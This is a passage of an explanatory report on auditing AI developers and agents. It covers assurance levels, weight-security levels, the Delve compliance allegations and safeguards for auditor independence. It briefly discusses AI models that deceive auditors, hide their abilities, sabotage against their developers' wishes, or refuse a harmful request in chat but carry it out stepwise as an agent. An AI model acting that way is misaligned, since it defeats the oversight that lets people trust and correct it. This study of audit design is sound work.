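SOC 2 and AIUC-1 cover different risks, so a buyer of an AI agent has reason to want both. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they are now piloting. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The payroll company would benefit from having both an accounting firm's tests of Larch's access controls and attack tests of the agent. That benefit depends on both sets of tests covering the same product, and Larch's current SOC 2 report predates the agent.

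### Auditing the whole developer

An audit of one agent could be enough for a payroll company, but governments, insurers and very large customers may need to know whether the developer as a whole is careful. Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing for this purpose. They define it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available, so these audits probably wouldn't cover most of the companies with AIUC-1 certificates.

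The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from how people and AI interact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. In each area, they would check whether the company's claims were true and whether its practices were good enough, so a developer that truthfully reported weak security would still fail the second check.

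The main argument for auditing a whole company is that an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. An auditor may examine the best-known product and miss an internal tool with wider permissions. The company may change a filter after the audit. Parts that are safe alone may be dangerous together, as when a model refuses a harmful request in a chat window but carries it out in small steps as an agent.

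The last case they describe applies directly to SOC 2 reports. A developer may protect its public service well while leaving its training computers or stored weights more exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the protections the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two leading developers, and think other thefts never became public.

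#### The four assurance levels

Auditors can't examine everything about a large AI developer, so readers need to know how closely the auditors looked. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how thorough an audit is.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Could it rule out deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company states | No |
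| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; sample logs; decision records; staff in several departments | That the parts it sampled are typical, and that nobody is actively deceiving it | No |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their internals; training data; any process or employee | That the monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Mostly, but not the most sophisticated kind |
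| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Yes, as far as any method can |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system from the outside, as a customer would, but with extra privileges such as switching off its safety filters. The auditor also reads documents and interviews a few people. This can reveal obvious failures, like a model that readily writes working attack code, but it would not reveal a gap between a good written policy and what staff do. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit.

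An AAL-2 auditor checks what the developer does in practice by repeating some of its tests, reading its records of release decisions, and confirming that the model being examined is the one customers use. The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 resembles that between a Type 1 and a Type 2 SOC 2 report. An AAL-2 audit should uncover sloppy work and selective reporting of favourable results, but probably not a secret project, because the auditor sees only samples.

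AAL-3 auditors stay for years, may look anywhere, and watch major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the developer has to pay them. Brundage and colleagues think a very suspicious outsider still would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were extremely high, so they designed AAL-4 for that situation. Several independent teams would inspect buildings without warning and test samples of hardware for tampering, and employees could earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power. Two rival governments might want this much checking before they trusted each other to keep an agreement on AI.

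The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It predicted that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of 2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might do so during 2027, but only if someone invested heavily in the methods. It roughly estimates that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. OpenAI could afford any of these, but a company like Larch might spend less than $1 million a year on its entire security team.

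An AAL measures how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, not how secure the developer is. AAL-3 auditors could conclude with great confidence that a company's security was terrible. If a developer advertises "an AAL-2 audit" without the conclusion, buyers learn how long the audit lasted and roughly what the auditors could see, but not whether they found the company secure.

### Testing a claim about model weights

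If a developer claims that its model weights are protected against theft by organised criminals, an auditor has to decide what counts as "protected" before choosing how to check the claim.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, sets out five security levels that are the usual measure of a developer's security. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

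| Security level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
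| SL5 | The same agencies when the target is a top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The claim about organised criminals corresponds to SL3, but SL3 also includes insiders, which the developer's sentence does not mention. Criminals can bribe or threaten an employee, so a developer that excludes insiders is making a much weaker claim than it may seem. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, excludes sophisticated insiders. Before starting work, an auditor should settle in writing whether the claim covers insiders.

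RAND's report recommends measures for reaching each level, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access to the weights, and hiring outside teams to attack the defences. RAND does not certify anyone, so a developer that claims to be "at SL3" may have assessed itself.

#### The claim at each assurance level

If the developer stores 30 copies of the weights on different groups of computers and protects one copy badly, a thief needs to steal only that one.

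At AAL-1, the auditor spends most of the time questioning a single AI system, which reveals almost nothing about who can copy the model's weights. The auditor can also read the security policy and interview the head of security. A careful auditor would notice if the policy required two people to approve every access but exempted contractors. But the auditor could justifiably conclude only that the defences would suit the threat if they worked as described.

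With AAL-2 access, the auditor can inspect some of the copies. If the auditor picks ten of the 30 at random, it has a one-in-three chance of including the weak one. If the developer picks them, it can leave the weak one out. The auditor could also hire a team to attempt a theft. The criminals RAND describes can spend up to $1 million, about the minimum price of an entire AAL-2 audit, so fully imitating their attack could double the price of the audit. A cheaper test would give the team an ordinary employee's login at the start and see how far it got.

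An AAL-3 team could check all 30 copies and watch for new ones, but it could still miss a copy that the developer never recorded. AAL-3 auditors look for secret training runs by accounting for the developer's computing power. This works less well for finding a stored file, which uses hardly any. At AAL-4, tamper-evident records should show each time somebody copies the weights, and surprise inspections would make an unrecorded copy riskier to keep.

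AAL-2 is probably enough for this claim, provided the auditor picks the sample. A developer has little to gain from secretly leaving its most valuable file unprotected, so carelessness is a bigger worry than fraud, and AAL-2 auditors are meant to catch carelessness. The developer would be much more tempted to deceive an auditor about dangerous behaviour that might delay a profitable launch.

#### Whether anyone has checked

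The reports and certificates that OpenAI and Anthropic list for their customers do not include an independent review of model weight security. Either company may have commissioned one privately, and a SOC 2 or ISO audit may cover some of the same controls. Anthropic's detailed post about protecting its weights is a self-assessment, as is any developer's statement about which RAND security level it has reached.

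This gap is odd because the methods already exist. Brundage and colleagues note that outside firms are more established in security testing than in other kinds of AI assessment. A developer could hire one of these firms to try to steal a dummy file, then publish the tester's name, the dates, the budget, the starting access and the result. These details wouldn't help a thief much if the developer fixed whatever the testers found before publishing.

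The gap matters less to the payroll company than to, say, a bank that pays for a custom model trained on its own records, because anyone who copied the model's weights might be able to extract some of those records.

### What outside reviewers have done so far

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators of AI models had the same access as ordinary users, and that they mostly measured what models could do and paid less attention to how companies managed risk.

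METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is the best-known example. Anthropic argued in the report that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its users' or developers' wishes. METR received non-public information about the methods and results, and in October 2025 it endorsed the conclusion that the risk was very low, while questioning some of the argument and evidence. METR was checking Anthropic's reasoning, which takes much less time than repeating all the tests. But the reviewer starts from the developer's list of dangers and may not think of others.

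Brundage and colleagues rated this review AAL-1, the lowest level. They are not entirely detached judges, because they include several METR employees and a co-founder of AIUC, but they were hardly promoting the review by giving it the lowest rating.

Outside reviewers examined OpenAI's safety work before the company released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Review before release is especially useful for such a model because the developer can't take the weights back afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. A rival has skills and computing power that many auditors lack, and some incentive to find faults. But it also has an incentive to be lenient if it expects leniency in return, and developers will hesitate to show a competitor their secrets.

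Government institutes in Britain and the United States have had some of the deepest access. In a small number of pilots, developers let them read a model's written reasoning or internal documents. The institutes don't depend on developers for money, which removes one conflict of interest, but they still need a developer's permission to test its models. Anthropic, for example, declined to submit a model for British testing in September 2026.

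The outside tests of OpenAI's Astra in 2026 show how much these reviews can differ in depth. Apollo Research spent three days, well short of the few weeks that AAL-1 normally takes, while the British institute ran enough attempts to measure the effect of a single instruction. A buyer could not learn from any of these tests how OpenAI stores customer files or weights.

More reviews are likely soon, because the leading developers have promised the White House to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Buyers can use the AALs to compare the results if the auditors publish, along with their opinion, what access and how much time they had.

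### Internal audit as a partial substitute

Large companies often have an internal audit team that checks other departments and reports to senior managers or the board instead of to the people it checks. Unlike outside auditors, such a team can start work immediately, already has permission to see secret material, and can return every week to check whether anyone has fixed the problems it found.

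Anthropic's sabotage report was reviewed by METR, an outside evaluator, and by an internal group that specialises in challenging the company's alignment work. Both accepted the overall conclusion but doubted parts of the argument. Their agreement makes it less likely that the internal group was simply being loyal, though one case can't establish how such groups behave when no outsider is reviewing the same document.

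Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance by itself. The company pays its internal auditors, who may also own its shares. They may find it hard to tell the board that a launch worth billions should wait. Even if they say so, the board can keep their report from customers.

Internal work becomes more useful to outsiders when an external auditor repeats a random part of it. Suppose an internal team tests 40 controls and reports that all of them work, but it did five of the tests badly. If the auditor repeats eight of the tests, the chance that at least one of them was done badly is about 69%, so the auditor will probably discover that the team is unreliable by doing a fifth of the work. Sampling works much better here than it would have for the rare break-ins in Anthropic's records, because badly done tests are common in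 this example.

A buyer can ask who the internal auditors report to, whether they can examine a product before launch, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated their tests. If the head of product sets the auditors' bonuses, their approval should count for little more than the product team's own.

### Giving auditors access safely

Developers reasonably object that outside access creates new security risks. If an auditor keeps a copy of the model's weights, thieves have another place to steal them from, and a small non-profit may have weaker defences than the company it is auditing. A firm that audits several competitors may also pass ideas between them, even unintentionally. Skilled outside testers also make serious errors, as they did in 2026 when test environments connected models to the real internet by mistake.

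The risk depends heavily on what the auditor needs. An auditor checking weight security does not need the weights, since a dummy file works just as well in a theft test. The sensitive material in that case is the description of the defences, including network diagrams and known weaknesses, which would help a thief. An auditor judging whether a model might be hiding its abilities may have to look at the model's internal workings, which reveal much more of the developer's technology.

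Brundage and colleagues collect several solutions from other industries. The simplest is for the auditor to work in the developer's building, or on a monitored laptop the developer supplies, and keep no copies. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members may see the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. A developer can also divide the work so that the person who studies the training data never sees the security plans. Confidentiality contracts and professional penalties would punish leaks but can't undo them.

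When an auditor works on the developer's equipment, the developer may be able to see the test questions. Its staff could then train the next model to answer them, and the auditor would have to write new ones. A good arrangement therefore has to hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer.

A secure enclave lets an auditor test a developer's model while keeping both the model and the test questions private. It is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data unreadable even to the machine's owner. The developer loads its model and the auditor loads the test questions, both in encrypted form. The chip then runs the tests and releases only the results that both sides agreed to in advance. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried the method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, but so far only with small systems that no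 customers use.

An enclave suits tests with a fixed set of questions. It is less suitable for an investigation in which each answer prompts a new question, because the two sides would have to keep agreeing on what the chip may release. It also can't help with interviews or reading meeting minutes, for which the developer has to let a person into the building.

Developers could also use security as an excuse to withhold evidence they would rather not show. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds something without good reason, as financial auditors can. They also suggest that an independent mediator should settle disputes quickly. A developer with a real security concern could offer the auditor a safer way to see the same evidence. If it doesn't, the auditor should state in its report what it asked for and did not get to see.

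## How an auditor's independence fails, and what protects it

An auditor who reports that a developer withheld evidence may lose that developer as a client. Audits of AI companies mostly follow the auditee-pays model, in which the company chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. SOC 2 reports, ISO certificates and AIUC-1 all work this way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Larch pays its auditor $40,000 a year and would normally stay for another four years, which comes to $160,000 in future fees. The auditor then finds that Larch's access controls don't work. If reporting this makes Larch 25 percentage points more likely to leave, an honest report would cost the auditor $40,000 on average. If the auditor signs a clean report instead, there is perhaps a 2% chance that someone finds out, and the scandal would cost the auditor $1 million. That averages $20,000,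 so an auditor who cared only about money would sign the clean report.

Most auditors also care about other things, including their licences, but the pressure to keep a client affects even those who would never knowingly sign a false report. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argues that most biased audits come from unconscious favouritism, because audits involve many judgement calls and people tend to make those in their own interest. Larch's auditor had to decide whether three failed access reviews out of 25 mattered. An auditor hoping to keep Larch as a client would find it a little easier to decide that they didn't.

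Larch can also get a clean report from an honest auditor. It can leave the email agent out of the audit's scope, and it supplies the list from which the auditor picks a sample. If Larch's managers drop embarrassing access reviews from that list, the auditor won't see them. A good auditor checks the list against another record, but Larch usually supplies that record too.

### The Delve allegations

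Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software to help companies get SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. Platforms like this collect evidence from the client, supply template policies and often introduce the client to an auditor. Insight Partners led a $32 million investment in Delve, and its post *Behind the Investment* praised Delve for making compliance cheap and easy, and for cutting three months of work to three weeks.

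In *Delve*, published around 19 March 2026, the pseudonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the AI start-up Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of clients. DeepDelver claimed to work for one of those clients and to have investigated with people from others. The main evidence was a spreadsheet, leaked in December, that linked to draft audit reports. Posts about the allegations drew millions of views, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

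#### What the leaked reports had in common

DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Another sentence appeared with the same grammatical mistake in 492.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that overlap of this kind is normal, because many companies adopt the same standard set of controls and auditors provide the templates. This is a reasonable answer for the parts of a report that describe controls, since two companies that both require two-step login can describe it in the same words.

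It is a much weaker answer for test results. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports in the leak had the same ones. Every report stated that no customer had left during the period, that no key employee's role had changed significantly, and that there had been no security incidents. Suppose 95% of young companies really do get through three months without losing a single customer, which seems generous. The chance that all 259 would do so is

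0.95^259 ≈ 0.0000017,

or about one in 600,000. One control in these reports was that the company had cyber insurance, but the result printed beside it was about incidents and didn't mention insurance. A customer who read that page carefully could have spotted the problem without any leak.

A careless auditor might have tested the other controls properly and left stock wording in place for these few. DeepDelver also alleges, more seriously, that some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its system, including an apparent test draft for a company called "g". Delve replied that it only gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls themselves and issue the final report. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports for several clients and found that only the auditor's signature differed. If that comparison is right, the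 auditors either changed nothing after testing or did not test.

DeepDelver also described fake evidence on the client's side, including ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place. Delve said these were templates that clients were responsible for correcting. In both accounts, the client clicks "accept" on a document that Delve wrote. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them.

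#### The auditors and the price

DeepDelver estimated that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients had used one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. It alleged that both were Indian "certification mills" with only nominal American offices. Delve answered that its auditors were independent, accredited and widely used by other platforms, and that clients could choose their own. Whether an auditor has a licence and does the tests matters more than where it is located, and the text of the reports is better evidence about the tests than an office address.

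If DeepDelver's estimate is roughly right, Delve had far more power over these auditors than any audited company did. A platform that sends an auditor hundreds of clients can take away most of the auditor's income, while a single client can take away only one fee. The platform also wants all of those clients to pass quickly.

The price should perhaps have worried buyers too. DeepDelver's company was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, but ended up paying $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the software and both audits had been free, that would have left $30 an hour for the testers. ComplianceHub, a trade website, advises buyers to look closely at any supplier that got SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a health-privacy certification together for under $15,000 in under 60 days. Buyers can ask a supplier what it paid, as it may not volunteer the figure.

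#### Delve's second reply

Within two weeks, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, acknowledged in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown too fast and "fell short" of its own standards. Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet those standards and stopping any automation involved in audits. These steps are hard to reconcile with its earlier assurance that the auditors were established and independent, though a company might also drop auditors simply because customers no longer trust them.

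Kaushik still denied the central charge. He called the posts a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with real material taken out of context, and said an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences to copy internal data. That may be true, and it would be a good reason to doubt the writer's motives. But his account also confirms that the spreadsheet was Delve's, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret the spreadsheet.

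Delve offered clients free repeat audits and penetration tests, with direct contact between client and auditor. That contact is an improvement, but Delve would still introduce the auditor and cover the cost. A client that wanted to convince a sceptical customer would therefore do better to find and pay its own auditor.

#### Clients, investors and courts

Inc. reported that three AI companies, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, were moving from Delve to rival platforms. Another client, Scape, published *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), which assured customers that its security controls existed and worked independently of Delve. This was probably the best Scape could do in two days, but it left customers with a self-assessment instead of the outside evidence they thought they had.

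Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its public directory. Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, called this "parting ways", according to The Tech.

One lawsuit connects Delve to a large data theft. On 27 March attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect software to AI models. These versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but the companies affected included Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. LiteLLM's maker had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. After the attack it stopped working with Delve and said it would get certified again through one of Delve's competitors.

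Law360's *Aaron C. Christian (Dallas, TX)*, a court listing, dates the resulting case, *White v. Mercor.io*, to 5 April 2026 in a federal court in Texas. ComplianceHub reports that the plaintiffs, who are suing on behalf of a proposed class, named Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve as defendants. They claim that Delve's certifications were fabricated and that LiteLLM displayed them to companies such as Mercor. Mercor was never a Delve client. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that an honest audit would have led LiteLLM to fix the weakness or Mercor to avoid the tool. That could be difficult, because the attackers got in by stealing the credentials used to publish LiteLLM, and companies with genuine SOC 2 reports lose credentials too.

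ComplianceHub noted in April that the claims were unproven and that no court had found any defendant liable. The public evidence is a detailed anonymous accusation, backed by documents that Delve partly acknowledges, and a denial that answers some points better than others. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications were flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the legal risk. Those companies would then have a reason, which most buyers of cheap audits have lacked, to choose a stricter auditor next time.

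Chio suggests in Corporate Compliance Insights that the underlying problem predates Delve, which may have industrialised it. The Delve case alone can't establish how common the problem is. That requires comparing what auditors report with the truth across a whole group of companies.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

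About half the plants, chosen at random, continued to pick and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to do back-checks, repeating a random share of each auditor's readings soon afterwards. In the second year, they paid auditors partly according to accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The true figure, according to independent readings, was 59%. Auditors had reported a large number of plants as just below the limit.

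Suppose a buyer had wanted to use these audits to find a clean factory. Before seeing any report, the buyer could expect 41% of plants to be within the limit. The auditors passed 93% of them, so even if every clean plant passed,

P(clean | pass) = 0.41 / 0.93 ≈ 44%.

A pass raised the probability that a plant was within the limit by three percentage points, about as much as the good security page raised the buyer's confidence in the invented example earlier. More than half of the plants that passed were over the limit.

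Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount compared with the usual differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked under both arrangements. They reported more truthfully at the plants where someone other than the plant assigned, paid and checked them, which suggests that the arrangement mattered more than the auditor's character.

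#### How far this carries over to AI companies

The result is the best available evidence that changing how auditors are paid and assigned can make audits more honest, but its setting differs from a software buyer's in a few ways that matter.

A second engineer can check an emission reading by measuring the same chimney a week later. Much of a SOC 2 examination can be checked in a similar way. If Larch's auditor reports that 22 of 25 access reviews happened on time, a second auditor can open the same records and count. For a judgement such as METR's, that the risk of sabotage by a model was very low, there is no correct figure to compare it with. A back-check could still catch an evaluator who never ran a test, but not one who ran it and interpreted the result too favourably.

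Gujarat's plants were also legally required to have the audit, and the regulator could shut them down. SOC 2 is voluntary, so a company that disliked its assigned auditor could switch to another certificate if buyers accepted it. The plants presumably cleaned up because they feared the regulator, and an AI developer has less to fear from a buyer such as a payroll company with 200 employees.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. This matters because back-checks are much easier to introduce than random assignment. An organisation could start repeating a few tests from SOC 2 reports next month without changing who pays for the reports.

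Finally, the auditors in Gujarat were very dishonest before the reform. Large accounting firms that audit companies such as OpenAI have more to lose, and nobody has shown that half of their clean reports are false. If their reports are already fairly accurate, a reform would improve them less.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

Without other information, a certificate can be a reason to trust its holder less. In the 2000s, many websites paid TRUSTe for a privacy seal to display. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for spam, spyware and similar problems. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified ones.

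Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe did little to check applicants and that dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. A well-known bookshop hardly needs a seal, but a site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses needs one badly and will be among the first to apply if the seal is easy to get. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did mark better sites, though its value was limited.

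One objection is that TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware. A site could say in its policy that it would send a great deal of email, and then do as it said. But few visitors would have read the seal that way. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission criticized TRUSTe more directly, alleging that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

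The same could happen to AI certificates if they became cheap and easy to get. A well-known developer with sound security can sell without one, while an unknown developer with weak security may need one to pass a buyer's first screening. A buyer can roughly judge how strict a certificate is by asking the issuer how many applicants failed or withdrew last year. If none did, either all the applicants were good or the test was easy.

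### AIUC as standard-setter, tester and insurer

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, decides which firms may audit against it, runs the test attacks on AI agents itself, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. ISO certification divides such jobs among separate organisations.

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it earns more when more agents pass. A demanding standard would shrink its market, and so would a strict accreditation process that left it short of auditors. If one of its audit firms did poor work, AIUC would have to choose between tolerating it and admitting that some of its own certificates were unreliable.

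An auditor that also insures what it audits loses money when an audit is wrong. If AIUC certifies a weak agent, insures it, and the agent then emails salaries to strangers, AIUC faces a claim. An ordinary SOC 2 auditor has no such financial stake in what happens after the report. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, is a good precedent. It inspected the boilers it insured, and because an explosion cost it money, it had a strong reason to inspect them properly.

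How much this helps depends on who buys insurance. As an invented example, suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying an agent, and wrongly passing a weak agent raises the chance of a claim by three percentage points.

| Insurance bought | Extra expected claims | AIUC's gain or loss from a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 gain |
| $1 million | $30,000 | $20,000 gain |
| $5 million | $150,000 | $100,000 loss |

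Insurance therefore gives AIUC a strong reason to be strict with heavily insured agents and very little reason to be strict with the rest. The calculation also assumes that AIUC pays the claims. Many companies in this business design and sell policies for a commission, while a larger insurer pays the claims. If AIUC works this way, the larger insurer has the incentive to be careful, and AIUC shares it only to the extent that bad results would end the partnership.

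An insurer can also protect itself without making anyone safer, by excluding a risk from the policy or charging more for it. It cares about the losses it has to pay for, which may leave out most of the harm to the payroll company's clients. The officer should ask Larch whether it has a policy linked to its certificate, who pays the claims, and whether the policy covers harm to Larch's customers or only to Larch. If an insurer has agreed to cover several million dollars in losses caused by the agent, that is decent evidence that someone outside Larch trusts it.

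AIUC could reduce the conflict fairly cheaply by having an outside accreditation body approve its auditors, as happens with ISO certificates. Its joint certification with the AICPA may add some outside supervision, depending on which of the two can discipline a bad auditor.

### OpenAI's dismissals and contact with METR

An outside evaluator can be financially independent of a developer and still depend on it for information. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still needs developers' employees to tell it which tests went badly.

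On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported the two sides' different accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

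The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives an evaluator access to secrets needs rules about who may send what, and an employee can break such a rule while doing useful work. Outsiders would need to see the policy and the messages to judge whether the three employees did that. Either way, someone at OpenAI who notices a misleading test result now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator, and may decide to keep quiet.

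If a manager sits in on every audit interview, or employees are unsure what they may say, a reassuring answer gives a buyer only weak evidence. American law partly addresses this problem in financial auditing by forbidding the officers of listed companies to mislead or pressure their auditors. An AI developer's contract with an evaluator could provide some of the same protection. It could list the subjects that staff may discuss freely, provide a private channel for the rest, and bar the developer from punishing anyone who uses that channel in good faith. The developer would lose some control over its secrets, and an occasional leak would be hard to trace.

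### Safeguards for independence and their costs

The calculation about Larch's auditor gives a rough way to compare safeguards. An honest bad report cost the auditor $40,000 on average and a false clean one cost $20,000, so a safeguard works if it makes the false clean report the more expensive of the two.

| Arrangement | Average cost of an honest bad report | Average cost of a false clean report |
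|---|---|---|
| Larch chooses and pays | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Compulsory change of auditor, one year of fees left | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Outside body assigns and pays the auditor | $0 | $20,000 |
| Larch chooses and pays; back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 10% | $40,000 | $100,000 |

**Disclosure of ties** does not appear in the table because it changes neither figure directly. It takes the least work of the safeguards, since the report needs only a page listing the fees, any consulting work, shared investors, and whoever introduced the auditor to the client. Knowing who made the introduction would have been the most useful to a Delve client. But disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paid some people to advise others on the value of a jar of coins, and rewarded the advisers when the others guessed too high. Advisers who had to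 disclose this reward exaggerated more than those who did not, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the added exaggeration.

**Rotation** forces a company to change auditors after a fixed number of years. In the table it works only near the end of the auditor's term, because in the first year of a five-year term the auditor still has four more years of fees to protect. An auditor who knows that a competitor will soon look through the same records also has more reason to be careful. But a new auditor may need months to understand how a developer trains and stores its models. Few firms can audit frontier developers, so a strict rule might leave some developers with no qualified auditor.

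**Pooled payment**, in which companies pay into a fund and somebody else assigns the auditors, removes the auditor's fear of losing the client. It is also the closest arrangement to the one in Gujarat. It would be cheap for the largest AI developers. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so annual audits of six leading developers would cost perhaps $6 million a year in total. For thousands of small suppliers like Larch, the fund would need staff to set fees, match auditors to companies and handle complaints. It would also have to punish lazy auditors, because auditors who are paid regardless have less reason to please anybody, including the buyer.

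It also matters who runs the fund. If the developers' own industry body chose the auditors, the developers would still have indirect influence over who audits them.

**An overseer of auditors** raises the chance that someone catches a false report. American accounting firms already have a mild version in peer review, which the AICPA requires every three years. That interval is long, since Delve's platform, if the leak is genuine, produced hundreds of draft reports in a fraction of the time.

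An overseer would not have to repeat whole audits. Suppose a firm signs 250 reports a year and 10% of them contain results for tests that it never did. If the overseer picks 20 reports at random and redoes one or two tests from each in a way that would expose the problem, the chance of catching at least one bad report is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

An overseer that received every report could also search them for identical test results, as DeepDelver did. The search would take a computer a few minutes, but suppliers usually treat SOC 2 reports as confidential and would have to agree to share them.

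The United States greatly strengthened its oversight of listed companies' auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In the previous year, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. The board is expensive, with a budget of roughly $400 million in 2025, and it has not made audits reliably good. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, though they deliberately choose many of the riskier ones.

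An overseer for AI audits could be far smaller, but it would need people who understand model security well enough to notice a bad test. Most of those people work for the developers and the audit firms, and many who join the overseer will want to return.

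## What customers and the public get to see of an audit

If the documents leaked from Delve are genuine, its clients had nearly identical SOC 2 reports long before anyone complained publicly. Few people could have noticed, because suppliers usually show these reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, and most of those customers would have seen only one. An audit produces several documents, and the more widely available ones contain less about what the auditor found.

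### Following one finding outward

Discourse, which makes software for online forums, is unusual in putting its whole SOC 2 report on its website. The 55-page *SOC 2 Report* (2026) covers the year to 31 May 2026. The auditor, Schellman, gave an unqualified opinion, the best result. It also found that Discourse had skipped two of four quarterly reviews of who has access to its systems, and two of four quarterly reviews of who can enter its data centres. Schellman calls the four quarters a sample, but they make up the whole year, so Discourse missed half of that year's reviews.

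Discourse's report has an unqualified opinion but also records missed reviews. SANS, which trains security staff, says an unqualified opinion means the auditor found no issues and every control worked. A reader who trusted that explanation would have no reason to look for the missed reviews.

| Document | Who normally sees it | What it would contain about the missed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Working papers | The audit firm | The records the auditor inspected, and probably which quarters Discourse missed |
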